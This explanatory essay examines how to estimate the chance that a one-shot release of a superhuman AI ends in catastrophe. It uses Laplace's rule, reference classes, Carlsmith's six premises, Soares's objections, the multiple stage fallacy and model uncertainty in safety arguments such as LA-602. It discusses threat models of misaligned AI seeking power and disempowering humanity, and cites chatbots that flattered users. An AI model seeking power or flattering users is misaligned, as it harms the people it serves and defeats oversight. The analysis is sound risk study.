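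P(next trial fails) = (failures + 1) / (trials + 2)

The rule assumes that, before any trials, every failure rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. Each trial makes some rates more plausible and others less, and the rule gives the average of all the rates, weighted by plausibility. In effect, it adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the record. Before Challenger's last flight, the space shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss, so the rule would have given a 1/26 chance, or about 4%, of losing the next flight.

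A one-shot release has no earlier trials, so the rule gives (0 + 1)/(0 + 2) = 1/2. This number contains no information about AI, because it comes entirely from the two imaginary trials, which represent the prior, or what a person believes before seeing any evidence. It also depends on how one divides the outcomes. If extinction, permanent loss of control and neither of these count as three outcomes, with one imaginary case of each, then catastrophe covers two of the three cases and its probability rises to 2/3.

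Karnofsky's 90% corresponds to a different prior, such as nine imaginary failures and one imaginary success. The estimated probability of failure is then (failures + 9)/(trials + 10), which is 90% before any trials. Someone who started from this prior before the first Shuttle flight would have lowered their estimate to 9/34, or 26%, after 24 safe flights. With more flights, their estimate would have moved closer to that of someone who started from Laplace's prior. Two people who disagree about a one-shot release can't converge this way, because there is only one trial.

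Forecasters therefore use trials from a reference class, and the estimate depends on which class they choose. The table applies Laplace's rule to the records above.

| Reference class | Testing before the run | What counts as failure | Record | Laplace's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First orbital rockets of start-ups | Engines and stages on the ground, simulation | Not reaching orbit | 7 of 8 | 8/10 = 80% |
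| New rockets from established builders | The same, with experience and parts from earlier rockets | Not reaching orbit | 1 of 7 | 2/9 = 22% |
| All Shuttle flights | Ground tests, glides and, after the first, earlier flights | Loss of the Shuttle | 2 of 135 | 3/137 = 2.2% |
| Last three versions of Shuttle software | Simulation and years of use | At least one error | 3 of 3 | 4/5 = 80% |
| Shuttle software in flight | Simulation and years of use | Loss of the Shuttle through software | 0 of 135 | 1/137 = 0.7% |

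Bridges would give a low number too. If, hypothetically, 98 new bridges had opened and none had collapsed, the rule would give 1/100. Engineers know the materials, can calculate the loads, and can test a bridge with heavy trucks before opening it to the public. But they sometimes miss something. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 and collapsed in a moderate wind that November. It would count as a success if the trial covered only opening day, but as a failure if it covered the first year.

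None of these classes meets the strict condition, because in every row the builders had tested the parts, and in most they had also learned from earlier versions. If the same people had built the same machines without any tests, they would surely have failed more often. So each of these rates is probably too low for an untested project of similar difficulty. Yudkowsky said nobody could know how difficult Friendly AI is compared with a rocket before solving Friendly AI.

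### Which cases are similar enough?

Choosing among these rows is an example of the reference class problem. Any new case belongs to many classes with different failure rates, and the record doesn't determine which class to use. A forecaster can take a weighted average, but still has to choose the weights. Giving the start-ups' 80% failure rate a weight of 0.8 and the established builders' 22% a weight of 0.2 produces an estimate of about 68%. Reversing the weights produces about 34%.

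Yudkowsky called arguments of this kind "reference class tennis". He used the term against Karnofsky in a dispute about whether advanced AI would resemble Google Maps, but it applies equally well here. In his account, such arguments have three features. There are many possible reference classes, and each side has a favorite. The new case differs from all the old ones more than they differ from each other. And each side cites its class to try to end the discussion, as if things always happened that way. He compared this to Socrates arguing that souls must be immortal because the sun comes back after it sets.

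A commenter objected that Yudkowsky had defined "reference class tennis" as a mistake, so the term excluded any sensible use of past cases. The commenter had also pointed out that refusing to compare cases can be a way to win the argument. Someone who says that only the details of the new case matter ignores all the evidence from similar cases, and may predict badly as a result. Karnofsky said that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how useful such comparisons can be.

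The second of Yudkowsky's marks seems the most serious for a one-shot AI release. A very powerful AI might work out what its engineers are planning and interfere, which rockets, bridges and flight software cannot do. This is a good reason to distrust a low estimate based on bridges, but it doesn't justify a high one by itself, because a forecaster who rejects every reference class is back at Laplace's half or whatever other prior they started with.

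### Cases missing from the record

Records of past attempts are also incomplete in ways that bias the count. In another online discussion, a critic responded to the argument that almost any goals an AI might have would lead to disaster if the AI pursued them with enough power. The critic replied that the same reasoning would prove that computer programs will crash, since almost any possible program crashes. Another participant added that almost any string of characters is gibberish, yet people write readable books. Authors and programmers don't choose at random. The critic also admitted that a fraction of all possible programs means little until someone says how to list them, because there are infinitely many.

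But a third participant insisted that most programs do crash. People rarely see it happen because programmers find and fix the faults before showing anyone the program. Anyone who counted only finished software would miss those trial runs and conclude that programmers nearly always get it right. Counts of maiden rocket flights have the same problem, because a company that keeps blowing up engines on the test stand may run out of money before it ever launches.

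Memory can bias the count the other way, toward failure, because disasters are easier to remember than first attempts that went smoothly. The commenter who said that people fail at nearly everything significant the first time was relying on remembered cases. Yudkowsky's examples of Viking 1 and Mars Observer are also biased, since he chose them because they failed. The critic of the catastrophe argument preferred to count how often engineers kill people by mistake, and thought that accidents like the *Titanic* and Tacoma Narrows were a small part of the harm that technology does. Most deaths come from risks that society accepts, as with cars, or from weapons meant to kill. First attempts look fairly safe by that measure, but much worse if a rocket that doesn't reach orbit counts as a failure.

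No historical record can include a technology that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to write it down. People have knowingly taken at least one such risk, when physicists relied on calculation to judge the danger before the first nuclear test in 1945. Any surviving list of these gambles will show only successes, so a perfect record would be weak evidence that they were safe.

### A failed rocket and a fatal AI

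A rocket has thin walls and engines that run close to their limits, and nearly everything has to work for several minutes without a pause for repairs, so a single fault can easily end the mission. Usually the rocket falls into the sea, but in 1996 China's first Long March 3B veered off course just after liftoff and crashed near a village, killing six people by the official count. Launch teams plan for such failures, and many rockets carry a system that lets a safety officer destroy them or shut off their engines in flight. Safety officials ended Electron's maiden flight in 2017 because equipment on the ground lost the rocket's data. That flight is one of the seven failures in the table, although nothing was wrong with the rocket.

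Most failed rockets just don't work, and an AI that failed in that way would be harmless. The critic of the catastrophe argument expected developers to build stupid machines first. Another participant in that discussion thought that a new AI would almost certainly crash soon after it was switched on, and expected many "mentally crippled" systems before one that worked well enough to be dangerous. A third concluded that if the code had that many errors, the first version whose intelligence worked at all would be very unlikely to have good goals as well.

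A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2012 reply distinguished two kinds of mistake. A programmer's mistake, such as dividing by zero, tends to stop the program, while a mathematician's mistake tends to leave a program that runs as designed but does the wrong thing. The commenter's example was a bug-free encryption program that uses a worthless cipher, so the user sends an important secret and later finds out that anybody can read it. Catastrophe from AI requires a mistake of the second kind, or at least one that leaves the AI's abilities intact.

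Karnofsky stipulated that the AI is vastly more intelligent than people, so his scenario excludes every release in which the AI fails to work. A closer comparison would be how often rockets fly to the wrong place when their engines run perfectly. The maiden flights in the table are a poor guide to that, because several of them ended when an engine stopped.

A forecaster who still wants to start from such records needs two numbers. If a release without a serious error never ends in catastrophe, then

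P(catastrophe) = P(serious error) × P(catastrophe | serious error)

If the chance of a serious error is 80%, as estimated for the start-ups, the chance of catastrophe is 8% if one serious error in ten is fatal, and 72% if nine in ten are. For the chance of catastrophe to exceed 90%, the chance of a serious error and the share of such errors that are fatal must both exceed 90%. The first is plausible for a project without any tests, given that seven start-ups in eight failed after extensive testing. The second depends on what a superhuman AI with a flaw in its goals would do, and rocket failures are no evidence about that.

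## How do separate ways of failing combine into one probability?

Records of first attempts don't show how often a flaw in a superhuman AI would be fatal, so forecasters often break the question into parts, estimate each part and combine the results. The answer depends as much on how they combine the estimates as on the estimates themselves. Suppose ten unrelated things could go wrong with a release, each with a 20% chance. The chance of catastrophe is about 89% if any one of them is enough to cause it, but about one in ten million if all ten are needed.

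### The faults Karnofsky named

Karnofsky thought that Wei Dai's point about mistaken security proofs understated the danger. In the passage that *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 1* reproduces, he names three faults that could lie in the AI itself:

- **The builders formalize their values wrongly.** For example, they want people to be happy, but their formula rewards the AI for making people smile.
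- **The values themselves are disastrous.** The builders write down exactly what they want, such as an end to suffering, and don't foresee that killing everyone painlessly would achieve it.
- **The AI has a wrong model of the world.** Its goal is safe, but it starts from bad assumptions or learns the wrong lessons from what it observes. The error might not show until the AI has already changed the world a great deal.

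He also expected that there were faults he hadn't thought of.

A 2012 commenter used two factors instead of a list of separate ways of failing. The first was the chance that a complex program surprises its programmers on the first run, which the commenter guessed happens with nearly all of them. The second was the chance that the surprise is fatal. The commenter guessed that it probably would be, perhaps almost certainly, for an AI that will reach the outside world and rapidly improve itself. The example was a list of settings for human comfort, including a temperature of 253 kelvin and a 40-hour working week. A misplaced decimal point in any of them could wreck the economy at best and end life on Earth at worst.

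The commenter seems to have made this kind of mistake. A temperature of 253 kelvin is −20 °C, and a comfortable room is about 293 kelvin, so the commenter probably subtracted 20 from 273 instead of adding it. Someone in the thread on Karnofsky's objection thought that the easiest way to build an evil AI would be to try to build a friendly one and get the sign of something wrong. The temperature error shows how easily a mistake can get into a specification. It doesn't show that the mistake would kill anyone, because people in an ordinary building would notice the cold and turn up the heating.

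### When one fault is enough

Suppose that any of ten faults would cause a catastrophe, that each has a 20% chance, and that they are independent, meaning that the presence of one makes the others neither more nor less likely. The builders escape only if they avoid all ten, so

P(catastrophe) = 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

Now suppose instead that a catastrophe requires five steps, each with an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened. Then

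P(catastrophe) = 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

The "any" calculation gives a much higher total, even though each of its parts is much less likely.

Karnofsky's scenario is close to an "any" case because he accepts SI's premise that even a small error is likely to be catastrophic, and because nobody can correct the AI after its release. Without these assumptions, more has to go wrong. If the builders can test the AI, a fault must escape the tests. If people can switch it off, they must fail to do so in time. If most errors are harmless, the fault must be one of the serious ones. A realistic estimate usually has both structures, because any of several faults could start the trouble, but everything that might limit the damage must then fail.

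The numbers here are only illustrations, and the estimated probability of at least one failure is easy to inflate. A forecaster could split "the builders formalize their values wrongly" into five smaller faults, give each one 20% as well, and get a higher total without having learned anything about AI. To avoid this, the forecaster should check that the chance of at least one of the five still equals the original 20%.

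### Faults with a common cause

The 89% figure depends heavily on the ten faults being independent. If they had a common cause, such as a mistaken theory of how an AI acquires its goals, all ten would be present if the theory were wrong and none otherwise. The chance of at least one fault would then be only 20%.

Most real cases probably lie in between. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the builders understand their AI well, in which case each fault has a 5% chance, and a 50% chance that they understand it badly, in which case each has a 35% chance. Each fault still has a 20% chance on average, but the chance of at least one is now about 69%:

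0.5 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰) + 0.5 × (1 − 0.65¹⁰) ≈ 69%

Dependence can also raise the total, if removing one fault tends to introduce another. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a blog post about possible routes to disaster, gives the example of restricting powerful AI to governments and trusted companies, which may reduce some risks but makes a dangerous concentration of power more likely. If two faults each have a 20% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is 20% when they always occur together, 36% when they are independent, and 40% when they never occur together.

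A common cause raises the probability of catastrophe when every step must go wrong for catastrophe to happen. If five independent steps each have an 80% chance of going wrong, the probability that all five do is 33%. If they all depend entirely on the same condition, they go wrong together or not at all, and the probability rises to 80%.

A participant in an online discussion used image generators to argue that the problems of making an AI safe may be less separate than they look. A good picture needs a pleasing composition, pleasing colors and much else. These problems were not independent, and developers solved them together, though a skeptic could have looked at the list and concluded that nobody ever would. Someone replied that the developers hadn't done it at the first attempt. The early generators produced crazy pictures, and the developers could keep improving them because a bad picture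 does no harm. The example is good evidence that one method can solve many problems together, but it gives little reason to expect the method to work the first time.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of the "all" kind is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith considered APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion. They also make plans and understand what power over people would let them do. He called a system "misaligned" if problems with its objectives would lead it to seek power in ways nobody intended.

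The table lists his six premises, his credence in each assuming the earlier ones are true, and how each applies to a one-shot release.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's credence | In a one-shot release |
|---|---|---|
| People can build APS systems and afford to | 65% | Already true |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | No longer matters |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | Becomes the question of whether this AI is misaligned |
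| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Merges with the next premise, because nobody can step in between |
| The power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | More likely, because nobody can stop the AI |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Drops out if permanent loss of control already counts as catastrophe |

Multiplying the six credences gives about 5%. Carlsmith said he would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all the premises, and in May 2022 he raised his estimate to above 10%. He called his numbers unstable. When he tried low and high credences for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

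Carlsmith's 5% was not an estimate for a one-shot release, but it can illustrate how much the conditions matter. Removing the first two premises and the last leaves 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4, or about 10%. This is still too low for the strict case, because Carlsmith doubted the remaining premises partly for reasons that a one-shot release rules out. He expected smaller failures to serve as warnings, and he thought the world might still respond effectively after a trillion dollars of damage. If a forecaster raises the last two factors to 95% each, the total becomes 0.4 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 36%. With those two values, the total could exceed 90% only if the AI were almost certain to be misaligned.

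These are not Carlsmith's figures, and the 40% for misalignment is only a rough stand-in, because he assigned it to a claim about which kind of system is harder to build, not to the chance that a particular AI is misaligned. His "all" argument also contains an "any" case, since his premise about damage concerns "some" of the many systems in use. A single release involves only one AI, so there are fewer chances for something to go wrong.

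### Soares's objection

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, called SI until 2013), used a shorter version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix. It has three premises: people can build APS systems, aligned ones are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones, and the misaligned ones disempower humanity. Carlsmith's credences of 65%, 35% and 20% again multiply to about 5%, while Soares's of 85%, 95% and 95% multiply to 77%.

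Little of this gap comes from when they expect powerful AI. Assuming APS systems are built, Carlsmith's numbers imply a 7% chance of catastrophe and Soares's imply 90%. They disagree most about whether misaligned systems would win. Soares expects a system's abilities to jump at some point. Having 90% of a design for deadly nanomachines doesn't give an AI 90% of a weapon, but finishing the design might let it kill everyone. Carlsmith replied that technologies often start out poor and improve gradually, as airplanes did after the first flights of a few hundred feet. More gradual change would give people a better chance of resisting.

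Soares also objected to the structure of the argument. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* describes Carlsmith's model as conjunctive, because catastrophe requires all of his conditions, and Soares's as disjunctive, because any of several conditions can cause it. In 2022 Soares wrote that survival requires the world to be in a state where someone can use AI to end the danger, researchers to solve alignment well enough, and the organization that builds the AI to be able to recognize a real solution and act on it. Each of these has further requirements. For example, researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. Soares put the chance of ruin above 90%.

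He anticipated the reply that these requirements have a common cause, and he agreed, because people competent enough to solve one problem are more likely to solve the next. He concluded that adding problems to the list can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. If there is a 10% chance that people are competent enough to meet every requirement, the chance of survival is at least 10%, however long the list is.

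One commenter complained that Soares had left out a crucial premise, that a rogue AI would succeed in defeating humanity. The omission hardly matters for Karnofsky's AI, since nobody can stop it. Some of Soares's other requirements also don't apply under Karnofsky's conditions. For example, racing companies and careless managers make a bad release more likely, but Karnofsky assumes the team has done its best.

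Eli Lifland, a forecaster, suspected that Carlsmith's framing had biased people's estimates of the risk downward. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argued that Carlsmith's steps focus on avoiding a catastrophe, when the real task is to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Imagining how a disaster would unfold requires a detailed story, and each detail is a reason to doubt that the disaster will happen. Imagining how the world becomes safe also requires a detailed story, so under that framing the details are reasons to doubt that the world will become safe.

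### The multiple stage fallacy

Yudkowsky objects more generally to "all" arguments, and calls the problem the multiple stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 75%.

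The low initial forecast may have been reasonable. The likely mistake was to keep the later stages at 50% on the supposition that Trump had already passed the earlier ones, since each success should have made him look like a stronger candidate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weak candidate has a 30% chance at each stage and a strong one has 90%, and that a forecaster thinks there is only a 10% chance that this candidate is strong. The chance of passing the first stage is 36%. Using 36% for all six gives a total of about 0.2%, but the correct answer is

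0.9 × 0.3⁶ + 0.1 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 5.4%

This is about 25 times as high. After four successes, the candidate has a 90% chance of being strong and a 74% chance of passing the last two stages.

Arbital lists other ways to get a total that is too low. People avoid assigning any stage a probability near 100% because it sounds overconfident, so each additional stage lowers the total, and a skeptic may be tempted to add more. Some stages may also be unnecessary, as when Trump won enough delegates to avoid the convention fight that Silver had listed as the last stage. Yudkowsky concluded that people should give up the method altogether.

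The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, and splitting an estimate into stages can be useful. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman defended his staged estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work, after Yudkowsky had criticized it. Kaufman said he had wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the number had been high enough. He thought the stages help people notice what a plan requires. Carlsmith similarly argued in the forum thread *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that leaving a claim in one piece can hide how many things have to be true.

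Carlsmith tried to check for the fallacy by redoing his estimate, first with fewer premises and then by asking how things would go well. He got about the same answer each time. But he had deliberately kept his numbers consistent and was used to thinking in terms of the six premises, so he didn't think this was much of a safeguard.

Arguments that any one of several faults would be enough to cause a catastrophe can go wrong in the same way as arguments that several stages must all happen. If ten independent faults really have a 2% chance each, the chance of at least one is 18%. A forecaster who thinks 2% is overconfident and uses 10% for each fault instead will get 65%. Someone who wants a high number can also keep adding faults, just as a skeptic who wants a low one can keep adding stages.

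### Bentham's Bulldog and his critics

The dispute resumed after Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger, reviewed the book and estimated the danger in five stages. He gave a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents and a 70% chance that ordinary training prevents catastrophic misalignment. If it doesn't, he gave better methods a 70% chance of working. If those fail too, he gave a 60% chance that near misses would lead people to shut the AIs down, and a 20% chance that the AIs couldn't defeat humanity anyway. A catastrophe requires that none of these five things happens, so his total was 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%, which he still considered an appalling risk.

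He knew about the multiple stage fallacy but denied committing it, because at each stage he had explicitly supposed that the earlier protections had failed. He also pointed out that people make the opposite mistake when they forget to multiply the probabilities of everything an argument requires.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that saying this doesn't remove the danger. Bentham's Bulldog had appealed to the outside view at each step, treating general uncertainty as a reason for a middling number. Harms gave an example of how this can mislead by making catastrophe look likely. Suppose a forecaster estimates humanity's chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and picks 99% every time because it sounds reasonable. The total chance that humanity doesn't survive is then 63%, though the forecaster knows nothing about most of those years.

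Harms also listed routes to disaster that the five stages leave out. Someone might use an obedient AI to kill people, a risk Bentham's Bulldog had separately put at 8%. One rogue AI might hold humanity hostage even if most AIs were aligned, or people might gradually lose power to AIs that outcompete them. These are good objections to 2.6% as an overall estimate, but most of them matter less for a one-shot release by a team with good intentions.

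For such a release, several of the blogger's stages no longer apply. Somebody has built the AI, there are no near misses to learn from, and Karnofsky stipulates that it is powerful enough to win. Catastrophe then requires only that ordinary training and better methods both fail, which has a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) on the blogger's numbers. If the better methods would need trial runs to work, the figure could be as high as 30%. This is again only an illustration, but it shows that the one-shot conditions alone don't bring his estimate near Karnofsky's 90%. To get there, he would also need to be much more pessimistic about whether training can give an AI good enough goals.

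### Is a slightly wrong AI fatal?

How good an AI's values need to be depends on what a small flaw would do. On the pessimistic view, human values are complex, because people care about many different things that no short formula captures, and fragile, because leaving out just one of them might ruin the result. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that shares nearly all human values but has no notion of boredom. It might find the best possible experience and make people repeat it forever.

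The argument also depends on the AI's power. An AI that gives no weight to something will sacrifice all of it for a small gain in what it does pursue. A weak AI can do only limited damage this way, but one that can reshape the world may destroy everything its builders forgot to include in its goals.

Whether neglecting one thing that matters is fatal depends on how the parts of a good future combine. Suppose ten things matter equally and the AI neglects one completely. If their values add up, the future keeps at least nine tenths of its worth. If their values multiply, so that each is essential, the future is worth nothing. Survival is presumably essential, unlike a particular style of music. An AI's willingness to accept correction may matter most, because people could then tell it about anything else they had left out.

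Carlsmith gives another reason why a flawed AI might be harmless. He distinguishes full alignment, in which a system would never seek power in unintended ways in any situation, from practical alignment, in which it doesn't do so in the situations it actually encounters. He expected full alignment to be very hard but was much less sure that practical alignment would be, partly because training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. The distinction is less reassuring for Karnofsky's AI, because an AI that is remaking the world will keep encountering situations that nobody planned for.

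Mathematical results don't settle whether an AI with slightly wrong goals would seek power. Several theorems seem to show that power is useful for most goals, but in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that there are serious problems with using the leading ones as evidence that AIs will disempower humanity.

The main evidence against fragility comes from language models. Developers trained them on huge amounts of human writing and then rewarded the answers that people liked, without writing down human values in a formula. Bentham's Bulldog argued that this naturally produces "a creature we like", and that existing models were nice and friendly. If so, training can convey much that nobody could have specified, and an AI's values might be close enough to human ones without being perfect.

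Harms disagreed about the facts. He pointed to Sydney, the persona of an early Microsoft chatbot, to Grok, and to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which came to flatter users because its developers had trained it on user approval. In conversation with Harms, Bentham's Bulldog conceded that the models had lacked agency, the capacity to pursue goals on their own, more than they had been nice. Harms also thinks that rewarding an AI for approved answers teaches it its trainers' biases along with their good intentions. If slaveholders had trained an AI this way, it would have learned to defend slavery. He doesn't expect more training of the same kind to separate the biases from the good intentions.

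These cases suggest that training often produces a flaw, but they show much less about whether a flaw is fatal. Sydney, Grok and GPT-4o all had something wrong with their values. They had no power to take over, so nobody would have gone extinct even if their flaws were of the fatal kind, and optimists can't cite human survival as evidence that such flaws aren't fatal. Another critic of the optimists added that even real affection might not protect people, just as humans' liking for dairy products has led them to farm cows.

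Harms says that he wouldn't believe language models were aligned even if everything about them seemed fine. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object to this sort of reasoning, saying that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers too little evidence for its title and makes claims that are hard to test. The objection is partly right, because if bad behavior counts in favor of the theory, good behavior must count at least slightly against it. But good behavior may be only weak evidence. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI has a fatal flaw, and that a flawed AI would still behave well 90% of the time while it was weak. If a safe AI always behaves well, seeing good behavior lowers the 50% only to about 47%. If the flawed AI would behave well only half the time, the estimate falls to 33%. So the pessimists need to say how often they would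 expect a fatal flaw to show early.

The table uses the same ten independent faults, each with a 20% chance of occurring. In the middle column, each fault has a separate chance of being fatal. In the last column, fragility is a single fact about the world, so either every fault is fatal or none is.

| Chance that a fault is fatal | Catastrophe if each fault differs | Catastrophe if all are fatal or none is |
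|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 9% |
| 50% | 65% | 45% |
| 90% | 86% | 80% |
| 100% | 89% | 89% |

The truth is probably somewhere between the two columns. Getting the sign of a goal wrong is more dangerous than leaving out a minor value, and a wrong model of the world might make an AI too incompetent to do much harm. But Yudkowsky's argument is about values in general, so someone who doubts it should doubt it for most of the faults. To the extent that fragility is a single fact, each fault added to the list raises the probability of catastrophe by less. Even with a thousand faults, the chance of catastrophe in the last column can't exceed the forecaster's credence that a small flaw is fatal.

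## Can a proof or expert review replace testing?

In Karnofsky's scenario, the builders have run no experiments, but they have a formal argument that their AI is safe, and 100 able people have checked it. If the argument is sound, it rules out every fault that could cause a catastrophe, including ones nobody has thought of. The estimated probability of catastrophe depends on how likely the argument is to be sound and how likely a catastrophe is if it isn't.

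### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A safety argument can end in a very small number, such as a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a number is conditional. It gives the chance of disaster if the argument is sound, and the argument might not be. Writing C for catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound", the full probability is

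P(C) = P(C | A) × P(A) + P(C | not A) × P(not A)

The last factor, the chance that the argument or theory behind a probability is itself wrong, is the model uncertainty. Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a million, has a 10% chance of being unsound, and leaves a 50% chance of disaster if it is. Then

P(C) = 0.000001 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 ≈ 5%

The 5% estimate is fifty thousand times the figure in the argument. It stays at 5% even if the builders refine the argument until its figure is one in a billion, but falls to 0.5% if they cut the chance that the argument is unsound from 10% to 1%.

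Ord and colleagues use milder numbers. They imagine a report that puts a risk at one in a billion. If its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster given a flaw is 1 in 1,000, the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. They also apply this reasoning to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and such reports should be taken at face value, the estimate only drops to about one in ten million.

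Doubt about an argument can raise or lower a risk estimate, depending on where the estimate starts. If it is close to zero, almost any estimate that replaces it will be higher, and if it is close to 100%, almost any replacement will be lower. Suppose someone has an argument that catastrophe is 99.9% certain, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is unsound, in which case the risk is 30%. The total risk is then about 93%, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 0.1% to about 7%. People who are nearly certain of catastrophe therefore need as much confidence in their arguments as people who are nearly certain of safety.

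The formula can also be used to work backwards from an estimate of the total risk. If the risk is negligible when the argument is sound, almost all of Karnofsky's 90% must come from the chance that the argument is unsound. A 95% chance of a flaw and a 95% chance that the flaw is fatal give 0.95 × 0.95, or just over 90%. The chance of a flaw must still be 95% after 100 people have looked for one, which is a strong claim about any argument.

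### How often do careful arguments fail?

Ord and colleagues collected error rates from research and medicine. One analysis estimated that journals would retract 0.1–1% of biomedical papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. The true rate of serious flaws must be higher, because journals fail to retract many flawed papers. In hospitals, where mistakes can be fatal, staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, roughly 11% of the statistical results had errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

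None of these rates is near 95%, but they come from fields with established methods, and mostly from short calculations. An argument that a new kind of mind will behave well would be much longer, and nobody has written a successful one to copy.

The same paper distinguishes errors of calculation, modeling and theory. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 to a calculation error, because one program used imperial units and another expected metric. A modeling error leaves out something that the existing theory could have covered. An error of theory is a gap in the science. For example, when Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it from within. The builders of the first superhuman AI would have the most reason to fear errors of theory, because they would have no mature science of how such a system acquires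 its goals.

### Two calculations about bombs

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb might get hot enough to start runaway fusion in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division of the American bomb project, did calculations that persuaded him this could not happen. The project exploded the first bomb in the Trinity test in July 1945.

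The best-known written version of the calculation, report LA-602, dates from the following year. Teller and two colleagues compared the energy that burning nitrogen would release with the energy that the hot region would lose as radiation. They found that the losses "always overcompensate the gains", as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. At the temperature where the margin was narrowest, the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. But only a bomb far larger than any then under consideration could produce such a temperature, and the physicists expected a further loss of energy, from electrons to light, to widen the margin. They still called for more work, citing "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

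LA-602's safety factor is a ratio of energies, not a probability. The often-quoted odds come from Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, through a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton wanted the project to go ahead only if the calculated chance was below three in a million. Later accounts present this limit as a calculated result and change the number. Horgan, in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, has Compton calculating odds of slightly less than one in three million, about a ninth of the original limit. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties*, the historian James Hershberg gives 3 in 10 million.

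Bethe later denied there had ever been such a chance, according to Inverse's *Did Oppenheimer Really Worry About Setting the Atmosphere on Fire?* He told Horgan that he had been completely certain before the test and had worried only that the initiator, which he had helped design, might not work. Whichever version of the odds is right, a calculated probability is the actual risk only if the calculation is sound. In 1945 the chance of a mistake about nuclear reactions at temperatures nobody had produced was surely greater than three in a million. But such a mistake would have mattered only if it was large and understated the danger.

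Nine years later, American bomb designers did make a large mistake in the dangerous direction. They expected the Castle Bravo test of March 1954 to yield about 6 megatons, and it yielded 15. Nielsen (2026) explains in *Which Future?* that the bomb contained two isotopes of lithium, and the designers thought only lithium-6 would contribute to the explosion. But the lithium-7 turned into tritium, a fusion fuel, much faster than they expected. Fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation, and a crewman on a Japanese fishing boat died. Ord and colleagues class this as a modeling error, because the designers understood the physics but left out a reaction.

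Nielsen is glad that physicists made their mistake about lithium and not nitrogen. The Bravo yield estimate was too low by a factor of 2.5, and the narrowest margin in LA-602 was a factor of 1.6. If the physicists had underestimated the energy from nitrogen as badly, that margin would have been gone, and the world's safety would have depended on the other margins. Two cases can't establish an error rate, but they make it hard to believe that excellent scientists with a strong reason to be careful will almost always get such a calculation right.

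### The collider reviews

Particle physicists have faced the same problem more recently. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in New York State in 2000, some people feared that it might create a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into strange matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without visible harm. An influential version of this argument put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues note that the argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

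The argument was flawed because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are safe, although nobody would have been left to observe its destruction. The experts missed this flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. It turned out to be harmless, because correcting for it gave an even lower bound, less than one in a trillion per year.

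For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, the main fear was that it would create a tiny black hole. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered in 2008 with three arguments, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail:

- Several physical theories imply that such a black hole would decay almost at once.
- A stable one would be dangerous only if it could quickly lose its electric charge, which it probably couldn't. With its charge, the ones that cosmic rays make would have stopped inside the Earth long ago and destroyed it.
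- A stable, neutral one would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

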